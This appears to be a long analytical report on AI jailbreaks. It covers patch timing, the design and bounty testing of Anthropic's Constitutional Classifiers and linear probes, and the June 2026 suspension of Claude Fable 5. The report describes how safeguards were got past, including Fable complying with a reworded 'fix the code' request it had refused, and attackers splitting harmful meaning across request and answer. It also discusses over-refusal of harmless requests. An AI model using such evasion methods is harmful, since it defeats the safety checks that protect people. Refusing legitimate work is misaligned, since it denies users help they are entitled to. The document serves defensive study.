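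A broad patch may also block too many harmless requests. Suppose the family-level patch blocks 0.5% of a million harmless requests a day, and the twelve narrow patches together block 0.01%. The broad patch prevents 40 days of exposure in total, but it blocks 4,900 more harmless requests every day, or about 1.8 million a year. That may be worth it for a jailbreak that gives real help with a biological weapon. It's hard to justify for one that yields only content that other models produce without a jailbreak, and the company might do better to keep patching variants as they appear. The company could also release the broad patch quickly and narrow it after collecting examples of the harmless requests it blocks.

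### What companies have disclosed about time to patch

Time to patch can be measured from a jailbreak's first use or from the first report of it, but a company often knows only the date of the report. Some of the most specific public figures come from Anthropic, which wrote in May 2025 that it could often resolve a jailbreak within one to ten days by adjusting its classifiers, while attacks that revealed a fundamental weakness might take weeks or months. Anthropic's draft severity scale allows a higher rating for jailbreaks with no foreseeable fix.

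The company also expected highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks to be available on at most one day in every five to ten, or about 36 to 73 days a year. If each fix took five days, a new public jailbreak of this kind could appear every 25 to 50 days without exceeding that estimate.

Nine months after these expectations were set out, Anthropic reported that it had not learned of any publicly known universal jailbreak since May 2025. But the ones it had found privately, through its bounty and outside testers, "took longer to remediate than we had hoped". It had fixed all except the most recent, but did not say how long the fixes took.

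Public exposure was therefore lower than Anthropic had expected, even though it patched more slowly. The jailbreaks were probably hard to find, or the people who found them kept them private. This is better evidence for making jailbreaks difficult than for fixing them quickly, but it isn't strong evidence for either. Anthropic's contractors also found no universal jailbreaks in private forums, and the company couldn't tell whether there were none or the contractors had failed to get in.

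Some fixes go well beyond a patch. After government testers found a universal jailbreak, Anthropic redesigned its safeguards to address the whole class of weakness. OpenAI describes repeated rounds in which the UK AI Security Institute attacked prototype systems and the company then strengthened them. Fix times from such tests would be a poor guide to fix times for a live service, since a company can change a prototype without disrupting customers.

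How often developers replace their classifiers is another indirect clue to how quickly they patch jailbreaks. Anthropic ran bounties on three generations of its production classifiers for biological weapons between April 20 and September 11, 2026, so it replaced them at least twice in under five months. A new generation may close many jailbreaks at once, but these dates don't show how long any of them had been open.

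Other cases are no easier to generalise from. The figure of five to ten months for the DAN prompts in 2023 is based on the release dates of model versions, and Anthropic patched Fable 5 in June 2026 during a government suspension. To work out a typical time to patch, outsiders would need the dates of each jailbreak's first known use, report and fix, and some measure of its breadth. A company could publish this information after the fix without describing the technique.

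### Techniques that nobody has reported

A company can't start patching a jailbreak until someone notices it. If a company had first seen the slowest-spreading prompts of 2023 when they reached Reddit, and blocked them within five days, it could have reported a five-day patch even though people had been sharing the prompts for 147 days.

Gaps in a company's own safeguards can also last a long time. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's classifiers did not run on its human-feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. Roughly 50,000 people had access to those platforms. This gap in coverage required no jailbreak and lasted eleven months, presumably because nobody had noticed it.

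Training on old attacks may help little against a new kind of attack. Piet and colleagues tested their retrained detector on two kinds of computer-generated attack that were absent from its training data. Among the prompts that produced harmful answers, it caught 14% of one kind and 10% of the other.

They also built a second system that judges prompts by their effect instead of their wording. When a model gives a harmful answer, the system replaces the original request in the prompt with ten other harmful requests, one at a time, and counts the kinds of harm in the answers. If it finds at least five, it treats the prompt as a reusable jailbreak. The system caught 79% and 51% of the same new attacks. But it works only after the model has answered, and it wrongly flagged 1% of harmless prompts, so the researchers suggest using it to alert human analysts.

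Other researchers look for changes across many prompts at once. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) describes an alarm that goes off when incoming attacks no longer resemble the known ones. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) tests a monitor that tracks a classifier's scores. It detected real jailbreaks in 17 of 20 trials, but the researchers had inserted them at a set moment, which creates a clearer change than a gradual shift on a live service. Automated attacks designed to fool that classifier received the same low scores as harmless prompts, so the monitor had no change to detect.

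The harm from this delay depends on what the first users can do before the fix. Peng and colleagues caution that patching alone may be inadequate if a single answer can cause serious harm. Even a long project may need only a short period of access. A jailbreak that worked one day in ten would be of limited use to someone who needed advice after every failed experiment, but someone who could save up dozens of questions and ask them all on that day would lose little. Anthropic thinks attackers are much more likely to benefit from sustained help than from a single session, but says it isn't confident about this.

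## Classifiers built to stop universal jailbreaks

A safeguard can stop the first users of a new jailbreak only if it works against techniques its makers have never seen. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are the best-documented attempt to build such a safeguard. The company published a first version in January 2025 and a redesigned one in January 2026. It paid outsiders to look for universal jailbreaks in both.

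People can word a request for help with a chemical weapon in many ways, but a useful answer always has to contain much the same chemistry. A classifier that has learned to recognise that chemistry therefore has some chance against a new jailbreak technique, whereas a patch has to be built from examples of the technique. An attacker can also try to disguise the answer, but the disguise has to fool the classifier every time, and the model has to stay accurate while writing that way, so a technique that works for one question might still fail over a whole project.

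### From written rules to a filter

The developers begin with a "constitution", a list of rules about what the classifiers should block and allow. In Sharma and colleagues' chemical weapons example, the harmful list includes acquiring restricted chemicals, and the harmless list includes explaining high-school chemistry. The harmless list matters because a classifier trained only on weapons chemistry might learn to block chemistry in general.

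A language model without refusal training then writes requests that fit each rule, along with harmful and harmless answers. The researchers expand this set by translating the examples, rewording them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. They also use a model to generate new attacks from descriptions of old ones, and add many ordinary harmless requests. If a new danger appears, they can edit the rules and generate new examples without first collecting jailbreaks by hand.

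The first version used two classifiers trained on this material. An input classifier checked the user's request. An output classifier scored the answer token by token as the model wrote it, and cut the answer off once the score passed a threshold. If the output classifier had waited for the full answer, the user would already have read it.

Each example used to train the output classifier has a single label, harmful or harmless, for the whole answer, but the classifier has to predict that label from the opening words, then from slightly more, and so on. The training adds up the errors of all these predictions. As training went on, the researchers gradually replaced the latest score with the highest score so far, to match how the filter works in use. With a threshold of 0.7 and scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.3, the filter stops the answer at the third token, and the later drop to 0.3 makes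 no difference.

### The prototype and its practical successor

Anthropic first tested a prototype that covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It invited 405 people to a bug bounty that paid up to $15,000 per report. Of these, 183 were active, meaning they sent at least 15 requests and the classifiers blocked them at least three times. Nobody found a universal jailbreak. Based on usage logs, participants spent an estimated 3,242 to 7,417 hours in total, with an average estimate of 4,720. The often-quoted "more than 3,000 hours" is the low end of that range. Participants submitted 113 reports and earned $95,000, nearly all for partial successes.

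One reported jailbreak looked universal at first, but the researchers then found a software fault that had let through up to 128 tokens of an answer after the classifier flagged it. Cunningham and colleagues (2026) list among the project's main lessons that a good classifier is no use if the software around it doesn't act on its warnings.

However, the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website. A filter that blocks so much should be hard to get past, but no company could sell a product that used it. The bounty therefore showed that strong resistance was possible with a high refusal rate, and Anthropic still had to lower that rate.

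The bounty also produced evidence about how much each layer of protection helped. Sharma and colleagues replayed a sample of the participants' prompts against several set-ups. A model with no safeguards gave a harmful answer to about 16% of them. This figure was probably low because participants had altered the questions so much to get past the filters. Refusal training lowered it only to 14%. Adding the input classifier cut it to 2%, and adding both classifiers cut it to 0.5%. Because participants had written these prompts to beat the classifiers, the comparison, if anything, understates how well the classifiers work.

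For the later version, the researchers used smaller classifiers, wrote a much longer list of harmless topics, reset the thresholds and narrowed the rules to chemical weapons. They then ran thousands of computer-generated jailbreak prompts against Claude 3.5 Sonnet with and without the classifiers. The attack success rate fell from 86% to 4.4%, according to Anthropic, and no single way of transforming the prompts got all ten test questions answered. The classifiers increased computation by 23.7%. On 5,000 real conversations, they raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which was too few to rule out chance.

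The 0.38 points come from rules that covered only chemical weapons. When the researchers applied the same improved method to the prototype's broader rules, the system refused about 1.74% of real traffic. That is far below 44%, but a service with a million requests a day would still refuse 17,400 of them. Each extra domain the rules cover is likely to add refusals, mostly for people with legitimate questions in that domain. Refusals of harmless chemistry questions rose more than the average.

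### Why the public challenge did not contradict the bounty

The computer-generated prompts could not adapt after a refusal, as human attackers can. In February 2025, Anthropic invited anyone to try to get a guarded model to answer eight questions on chemical weapons. The challenge drew 339 participants, who held more than 300,000 chats and spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody cleared all eight questions in the first five days, but four entrants did in the last two, and Anthropic divided $55,000 among them. One had a universal jailbreak, and one had the borderline case described earlier. The other two had used several separate jailbreaks, according to *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, an account by HackerOne, the bug-bounty company that worked with Anthropic on the challenge.

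The bounty produced no universal jailbreak in 3,000 hours and the later challenge produced one within a week, but under different conditions. Anthropic had reworked the system between the two events to refuse far fewer harmless requests, so the two groups probably faced different filters. The questions differed too. Challenge participants also got immediate automated feedback on whether an answer was detailed enough, while bounty participants got one submission and one retry for most of the bounty. Anthropic points out that a real attacker would have to test an answer by following it, which takes far longer. The company also left the classifiers unchanged throughout the week, though on a live service it could have patched them.

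Chance alone could explain much of the difference. Suppose the two systems were equally strong and people found one universal jailbreak per 3,700 hours on average. A group that worked for 4,720 hours would still find none about 28% of the time, and one that worked for 3,242 hours would find none about 42% of the time. A search of this size can show that universal jailbreaks are rare, but it can't show whether none exist or whether finding one takes a few thousand hours of collective effort.

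The 4.4% success rate is also consistent with a human success. It means 44 of every 1,000 prepared prompts worked, and a person who sees which attempts work can build on them.

The challenge also gives some of the best evidence that a safeguard can keep most jailbreaks from being universal. By Anthropic's count, 339 people passed the first question and four passed the eighth. The safeguard evidently left many narrow jailbreaks and almost no broad ones, as its designers intended. But two winners used several jailbreaks each, which shows that a determined person can make up for the lack of a universal jailbreak by collecting narrow ones, at least when the task has only eight questions.

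### What changed in the 2026 version

Further testing showed a structural weakness in the first design. One classifier read only requests and the other only answers, so attackers could spread the harmful meaning across both without either looking bad by itself. Such attacks usually made the model less capable. Cunningham and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 a set of graduate-level science questions, which it answered with 74% accuracy normally, 49% under one attack and 32% under another. The gap between the two attacks suggests that someone could find one that reduces accuracy less, so the researchers didn't want to rely on this loss as a safeguard.

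An "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the request that led to it, replaced the input classifier and made the separate output classifier unnecessary. This change roughly halved the rate at which testers found serious jailbreaks, but it used 50% more computation than the old pair.

To save money, the researchers put a cheaper classifier in front of the better one. The cheaper classifier screens every exchange and passes on the suspicious ones. Because it doesn't refuse anything itself, many false alarms are acceptable. In their test, it cost about a third as much as the better classifier and passed on about 10% of traffic, so the two together cost about 43% as much as running the better one on everything (1/3 + 1/10). Newer models and more efficient software brought the total cost reduction to a factor of 5.4.

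The largest saving came from replacing the cheap classifier with a "linear probe". While a model writes, it produces long lists of internal numbers at every token. A probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

p(harmful) = σ(w · a + b)

Here *a* is the list of internal numbers, *w* the weights, *b* a constant and σ a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The model has already computed *a*, so the probe only has to do the multiplication. For one open-weight model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that this takes about 377,000 operations per token, while a small separate classifier takes 8 billion, about 21,000 times as many.

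A probe this simple would raise many false alarms without two adjustments to its training. First, the researchers averaged its scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word wouldn't set it off. Second, they gave most weight to the points where the probe's scores were already highest, because a harmful exchange usually begins harmlessly even though the whole exchange is labeled harmful. Training then penalizes the probe only slightly for giving the harmless opening a low score, but heavily for a confident alarm in a harmless exchange.

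In the final system, the probe screens all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to an exchange classifier. For those exchanges, the system combines the two scores, weighting the probe at 0.55 and the classifier at 0.45. The combination works better than either part alone because they tend to miss different attacks. According to Anthropic's plain-language account, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, an attacker can manipulate a model's output more easily than its internal activations.

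The table below gives the results for the four designs that Cunningham and colleagues compared. A jailbreak is high-risk if it got the model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

| Design | Computation (last generation = 100) | Refusals on real traffic | High-risk jailbreaks | Attempts | High-risk jailbreaks per million attempts |
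|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation, separate classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 | 19 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 | 9 |
| Two-stage, cheap classifier first | 28 | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 | 9 |
| Final version, probe first | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 | 5 |

Anthropic reports a 40-fold reduction in computation relative to the exchange classifier, which uses the most computation of the designs in the table. Relative to the previous generation, the reduction is about 29-fold. Anthropic estimates that the final version would add about 1% to the computation for Claude Opus 4.

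The size of the drop in refusals also depends on the baseline. Anthropic describes the final system's 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the January 2025 system's 0.38%. But the last-generation system in the table refused only 0.073%, and the two intermediate designs refused slightly less than the final one, so most of the improvement came before the probe. The 0.05% figure comes from running the final system on a month of real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in December 2025. It counts every request the system flagged, some of which may have been harmful.

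At a refusal rate of 0.05%, a service with a million requests a day would refuse 500 of them. Most users would never notice, but scientists might, because the probe alone flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

### What got through

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version. None got all eight questions answered with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. After 30 hours, one tester found a high-risk jailbreak, defined as one that gets at least six of the eight questions answered with at least half that detail. Such a technique could still save someone with a long project a great deal of time.

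The earlier designs did worse. Testers found four jailbreaks of the last-generation system that answered all eight questions at the half-detail standard, after 27 hours on average, and one of the exchange classifier, after 100 hours. Nobody in the bounty got the two-stage design to match an unguarded model on all eight questions, but expert testers outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks. The final version differs from that design mainly in its use of the probe, so experts with the same tools and patience might well have broken it too. The 1,736 hours of bounty work can't show whether they would have.

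The fall from 19 high-risk jailbreaks per million attempts to five is also less certain than it looks. At the last generation's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce about 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. The evidence is firmer for the three newer designs together, which had eight in 993,000 attempts, less than half the old rate.

Even this comparison isn't a controlled experiment, because the designs protected different models. For the two most recent designs, Anthropic also raised the top reward to $35,000, replaced four of the eight questions and gave testers the old questions to practise on. It paid more for broad jailbreaks and less for narrow ones. These changes should have made high-risk jailbreaks easier to find or more rewarding to look for, so they probably don't explain the improvement. But a few very skilled testers can find most of the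 jailbreaks in a bounty like this, so a change in who took part could have affected the results more than the change in design.

### How much eight questions can show

Anthropic tests only eight or ten questions, and a useful technique can fail an all-or-nothing test by missing just one. The high-risk measure partly addresses this problem. The imaginary technique from earlier, which works on 75% of requests, would clear all eight questions only 10% of the time but would count as high-risk about 68% of the time. The one high-risk jailbreak therefore matters more than the absence of a universal one when judging how safe a system is.

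The grading adds uncertainty in both directions. Sharma and colleagues think that the most successful reports in the first bounty mainly exploited the grader. A long answer could earn points for scattered technical details without being much use, so some of the jailbreaks that counted may have been worth little. But participants got paid once they reached half the detail, which gave them less reason to look for better jailbreaks. In the later bounties, Anthropic added a bonus for answers with at least three quarters of the detail.

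Narrow attacks are a more basic problem, because the design allows them. Everyone who passed only the first question of the public challenge got an answer the model should have refused to give. An expert stuck on a single step may need only one such answer, so the company still has to monitor accounts and patch the narrow jailbreaks that matter most.

The classifiers also protect only the domains their rules cover. Both papers are about mass-casualty weapons, so they give no evidence about fraud or phishing, which make up much of what the paid services advertise. Anthropic can write rules for other domains, and it has since built classifiers for cyberattacks to protect Fable 5. But the approach depends on being able to describe harmful content. Few people outside specialised laboratories need details of how to produce a nerve agent, whereas programmers legitimately ask for help with security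 flaws every day. Equally strict classifiers would therefore block many more harmless requests in cybersecurity than in chemistry.

### Company bounties and outside tests

Anthropic has an interest in good results because it was testing its own product, and it wrote the questions, built the grader and decided which jailbreaks counted as universal. However, it has also published some unfavorable results, including the 44% refusal rate and the footnote about the expert testers, and outside groups such as FAR.AI tested versions of the system. Other companies have published less information that could be used for comparison.

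OpenAI also uses two stages, according to Cunningham and colleagues. A fast classifier checks whether a conversation is about a dangerous topic such as biology, and if it is, a second classifier that uses more compute examines it. Anthropic's first stage instead looks for signs of a jailbreak attempt. OpenAI has run universal-jailbreak bounties for several products. Its *Bio bug bounty* covered ChatGPT agent, a version that carries out tasks for the user, and offered the same rewards for ten questions as the *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025). The successor for GPT-5.5 covered the model only in the company's desktop programming tool. In July 2026, OpenAI made the bounty a continuing private programme, starting with GPT-5.6 (*Bio Bug Bounty*, 2026).

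These announcements give the rules and rewards but not how many people took part, how long they spent or what they found, and participants sign confidentiality agreements. The top reward may have risen to $50,000 because universal jailbreaks had become harder to find or because OpenAI wanted more people to look, but outsiders can't tell which without the results.

Google handles jailbreaks mainly in its safety reports. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), on one of its latest models, assesses how severe jailbreaks are and how well the safeguards resist them, treating cybersecurity separately from chemical and biological harm. Google also has a bug bounty for its AI products, which Arghire covered for SecurityWeek, but it is for security flaws. Each company sets its own questions and thresholds, so their results couldn't be used to rank the three sets of safeguards even if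 all of them were public.

Government testers offer a more independent check. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) broke every system it tested, though some took far longer than others. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* says that the time needed to break two models released six months apart differed about 40-fold for biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended domains. It also reports that protection varied greatly between companies and between kinds of request. AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reports that the institute later found universal jailbreaks against the classifiers that Anthropic and OpenAI had deployed. The institute told both companies before publishing so that they could add countermeasures.

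A bounty that nobody wins is evidence about what the kind of people who entered it can do. Anthropic designed its classifiers mainly to stop people without much expertise, and the public results support the claim that such people would struggle to find a universal jailbreak. A government laboratory has far more skill and time than most attackers, but an amateur could still get a broad technique from someone more capable.

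## The June 2026 suspension of Claude Fable 5 and the severity scale that followed

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, it said that people would probably find jailbreaks and that it aimed to keep them narrow. Three days later, the US government forced the model offline over a jailbreak that Anthropic considered narrow. The dispute was partly political, but the two sides also disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was, a judgment every company has to make before it patches one. In July, Anthropic published a draft scale for measuring the severity of jailbreaks.

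### Nineteen days offline

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Fable to the public with its strongest safeguards yet. It gave Mythos, which has fewer safeguards, to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for organisations that defend critical software.

On the evening of Thursday, June 11, Amazon told officials that its researchers had got past Fable's safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and also sells access to its models. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Once And Future Fable #3* collects several conflicting accounts of how this began, including a *Financial Times* report that Amazon's chief executive raised only broader concerns about advanced models, and an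 anonymous claim that the White House had asked Amazon to run the test.

Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable. A source at the company told Axios that at 1 p.m. the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down and did not explain the threat. The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m. It barred foreign nationals in the United States or abroad, including Anthropic's own employees, from using either model without a licence. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to say that the models would have to come offline, Lutnick replied that this was the goal, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026).

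Anthropic sent engineers to Washington. A US official told Axios that the company wanted to show it had already solved the problem. But the National Security Agency and the Commerce Department's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), judged the first changes insufficient, and Anthropic made more.

According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the Commerce Department allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos again on June 26. The department withdrew the controls on both models on June 30. In his announcement, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Lutnick cited a new evaluation of the "diversion risks", the chance that the models would end up with the wrong users. Fable returned on July 1.

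Several agencies had to approve the models' return, but Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that the original order had not gone through an interagency review and that the law didn't require one (S&P Global, 2026).

### What Amazon's researchers did

The fullest public account of Amazon's report comes from Katie Moussouris, who set up the first bug bounties at Microsoft and the Pentagon and now runs Luta Security. Anthropic chose her to review the report and gave her a copy, but she told *The Atlantic* that Anthropic was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026).

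Moussouris describes the experiment in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers took open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. They asked Fable, Mythos and Claude Opus to review the code for security problems. Fable refused, but complied when they asked it to fix the code instead. After several manual steps, they had scripts that tested whether the fixes worked.

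Moussouris says this was not a bypass, because defenders need a model to repair code. But if a jailbreak is any way of prompting that gets past a safeguard, this was one, since Fable gave much of what it had refused to provide when the request was worded differently. This does not establish how widely the technique worked or whether the answers helped an attacker.

Anthropic's own description changed slightly. On June 12, it mentioned only a small number of known, minor vulnerabilities. On June 30, it added that the model had in one case produced code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. That code may be one of the scripts Moussouris describes, because a script can test a repair by attempting the attack the repair should stop. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, told Axios that these demonstrations seemed to be what alarmed the White House. Attackers can use them as a blueprint,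 but security teams also use them to understand what to fix (Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026)).

Anthropic tried the same tasks on less capable models to find out whether the answers gave an attacker anything new. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same vulnerabilities. Every model tested, at least eight, could produce the demonstration, including Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smallest. Anthropic has the most to gain from this result, but anyone with the report could check it on publicly available models.

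### The government's case

On June 13, David Sacks, co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, set out the administration's position, describing the jailbreak as a breach of the barrier between a consumer product and the unrestricted cyber capabilities of Mythos. In his view, a bypass that lets someone operate a cyberweapon is hard to call anything but serious. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), Sacks said that officials had asked Amodei to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and that the government acted "reluctantly" after Amodei refused. He wanted the restriction lifted once Anthropic had patched the jailbreak.

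The legal order relied on a different argument. Lutnick wrote to Amodei that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models or obtain them through others, according to a Reuters report published by iTnews, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. This would be a concern even with perfect safeguards, but a jailbreak makes it worse.

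An administration official also told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats of this kind, because none surpassed the bar Mythos had set. This answers the complaint that the government had singled out one company for a weakness that other companies' models shared. The two sides disagreed because officials judged the danger by how capable the model behind the safeguards was, while Anthropic judged it by the answers that had got past them.

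The officials had a point, because known and planted flaws are useful for checking whether a model will look for flaws at all but are too easy to find to show how much the technique could achieve. Anthropic's comparison with weaker models shows that the answers in the report gave attackers little, but it doesn't rule out that the same technique could produce more dangerous answers on harder code.

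Mowshowitz, who thinks the order was absurd, compares this worry to concern about a bear that has left its cage and eaten two flowers, hurting no one but still loose. To settle the matter, he suggests a test on real, unpatched code with a flaw that Mythos could find and exploit but Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not. One group would attack the code using Fable and the reported technique, and another would use the weaker models, with neither group told where the flaw was. If the first group did no better, the technique would have provided no capability gain on that code. Anthropic concluded that the technique exposed no capability unique to Mythos, but the tests it describes cover only the examples in Amazon's report.

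A weaker complaint came from an official who told Axios that Anthropic had known a jailbreak could happen and released Fable anyway (*They screwed us*, 2026). Anthropic had publicly acknowledged that possibility, and every company with a public model has released it knowing the same. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) notes that Fable's model card, the document published with the model, described a jailbreak that the UK AI Security Institute had developed within hours for single exchanges and extended within days to longer tasks. Anthropic also says it had the government's explicit approval to release the model.

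Accounts differ on how Anthropic responded on June 12. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have come if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. A source close to the company denied that Anthropic had refused to resolve the issue. Politico, cited in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions*, reported that Amodei argued in three phone calls that the bypass wasn't a jailbreak that would let people use the model without its safeguards. Even Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic should have taken the model down while it made that argument, as a matter of practical politics.

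### Anthropic's case and the outside experts

Anthropic argued that if every developer had to recall a model over one narrow jailbreak, nearly all new releases would stop. It said every safeguard in the industry was vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks and that people would probably find universal ones eventually. Axios also noted that perfect resistance to jailbreaks might be impossible.

Anthropic had planned for this by aiming to keep jailbreaks either narrow or very expensive to find. It kept Fable customers' data for 30 days to support the monitoring meant to catch the rest. When a company learns of a new technique, it can search stored conversations for earlier uses and work out how the technique got through. Anthropic admitted that the policy had a drawback, since many businesses don't want a supplier to keep their data.

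A rule that any jailbreak is grounds for withdrawing a model would give companies little reason to design safeguards that keep jailbreaks narrow. Keeping them narrow takes staff time and blocks harmless requests. Under that rule, a narrow jailbreak would have the same consequence as a universal one, so a company might do better to spend less on limiting breadth and more on hiding or disputing each report.

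Stamos organised an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. It had more than 40 signatures by Sunday evening and nearly 150 two days later, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). The signatories, who included security chiefs and researchers from companies such as Adobe, Zoom and Nvidia, argued that the order had taken the best models away from defenders and that other leading models had the same issue. Stamos added that Fable could not search an entire program as large as the Linux kernel for security flaws, and that only the Mythos models could turn demonstrations into fully autonomous attacks (Axios).

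Moussouris wrote that her colleagues had signed without reading Amazon's report, so their letter is better evidence of how defenders use these models than of what Amazon found. The order also affected people who test safeguards. Mowshowitz points out that it shut out the UK AI Security Institute, one of Fable's main testers, and that the administration refused a British request for an exemption.

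CNAS takes a position between the two sides. It wants the government to match its response to the jailbreak's severity, from a patch, to broader safeguard changes, to restricting access to verified users, to cutting off public access. By Sacks's account, officials first asked for a fix. They then skipped to the last step within about a day of Amazon's call, before anyone had agreed on how severe the jailbreak was.

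### Blocking harmless requests on purpose

Much of the disagreement depends on what Fable's classifiers were supposed to block. In early July, Anthropic published the categories it uses for cybersecurity.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits, finding flaws that other models cannot | Block until Anthropic can better verify users |
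| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
| Benign | Debugging, repairing simple or known flaws | Allow, with some accidental blocks |

"Dual use" means that attackers and defenders both need the capability. An attacker and a professional tester may ask for the same exploit, and the classifier can't determine from the request whether the person has permission to use it.

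Amazon's researchers asked for something near the border between benign use and low-risk dual use. Repairing a known flaw is classed as benign, while finding a flaw that other models can also find is classed as low-risk dual use. But Anthropic published these categories after the dispute, so they aren't evidence that everyone understood the boundary beforehand.

Anthropic's "safety margin", the range of probably harmless requests that it blocks on purpose, also limits which requests a jailbreak can get through. Suppose a classifier scores requests for suspicion from 0 to 100, requests become harmful at 60, and a jailbreak lowers every score by 20 points. If the classifier blocks everything from 60 upwards, the jailbreak lets through requests that would normally score below 80, including many harmful ones. If it blocks everything from 30 upwards, the jailbreak lets through only requests that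 would normally score below 50, all of them harmless. However, the lower threshold also blocks harmless requests that score between 30 and 60 for users without a jailbreak.

Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable than for any earlier model, and judged that all the jailbreaks reported by the end of June had reached only the margin or, at worst, ambiguous requests. By that standard, the design worked in the Amazon case, though it looked like a failure to outsiders because the model refused a request and then did something very similar.

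A larger margin will produce more cases like this. GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws without a bypass, so a researcher running the same test on it would have had no jailbreak to report. A government that counts bypasses without considering what they unblock will therefore treat the more cautious company as less safe.

The margin also made Fable less useful. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* says its filters were almost certainly stricter than those of any other leading model. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable scored 93% on a test of graduate-level science questions and came second. When testers counted its refusals as failures, it scored 56% and came 94th.

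The same article describes a test of longer tasks. Fable passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself, Opus 4.8 passed 17.6% of those the safeguards redirected to it, and the overall pass rate was 22.0%. These figures imply that the safeguards redirected roughly 15% of the tasks and lowered the overall score by less than one percentage point. Strict safeguards therefore mostly hindered people working in the subjects they covered. Both tests measure all of Fable's safeguards together, and the science questions are more informative about the biology and chemistry filters than about the cybersecurity ones.

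### A patch for one technique

Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the behaviour described in Amazon's report. It blocked the specific technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic said the answers in the remaining cases might not be detailed enough to help an attacker. The classifier also flagged harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging, though the company didn't say how much more often.

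The 99% figure applies to the technique as Amazon reported it, not to modified versions. In experiments by Peng and colleagues, modifying a technique made patches less effective. Anthropic trained the classifier on a behaviour rather than one exact wording, so it probably covers some variants, but the company has not published a success rate for them.

Even a 1% success rate can matter if an attacker keeps trying. If each attempt independently had a 1% chance of working, the attacker would have about a 50% chance of succeeding within 69 attempts. Monitoring should make this harder, since an account with dozens of blocked security requests in a row is easy to notice.

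The patch's benefit is also unclear. When the classifier blocks a request to Fable, the system sends it to Opus 4.8. Anthropic's tests had shown that Opus 4.8 could find the same vulnerabilities, so a user who tried the examples in Amazon's report could probably still get a similar answer. The patch improves security only when the technique would have extracted something from Fable that Opus 4.8 can't provide, and nobody had publicly demonstrated such a case.

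Before the patch, Moussouris had predicted that Anthropic could not meaningfully fix the behaviour and that any attempt would weaken the model for defenders. She was only half right, because the patch did block the technique, though it also caused extra refusals for ordinary programmers. After Fable returned, Moussouris complained of "trigger-happy guardrails" that got in defenders' way without removing the underlying bugs.

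The case is also weak evidence of how fast Anthropic can patch. Twenty days passed between Amazon's call and Fable's return, but Anthropic can train a classifier in under an hour, so most of the time presumably went on testing, further changes and negotiation. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards from before and after the change and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". That is surprising, since a failure of the earlier safeguards had led to the shutdown, though the government had never published the standard it was applying.

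To get the controls lifted, Anthropic promised officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, more staff and computing power for joint research, and prompt information about significant jailbreaks. The Miami Herald's *Anthropic works with White House after AI security scare* compares the process to writing a rulebook after the game has started.

### How the draft severity scale works

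Anthropic's Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale (CJS) is an attempt to write part of that rulebook. Anthropic developed the draft with its Glasswing partners, and Amazon was among the companies that took part. The scale has five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below.

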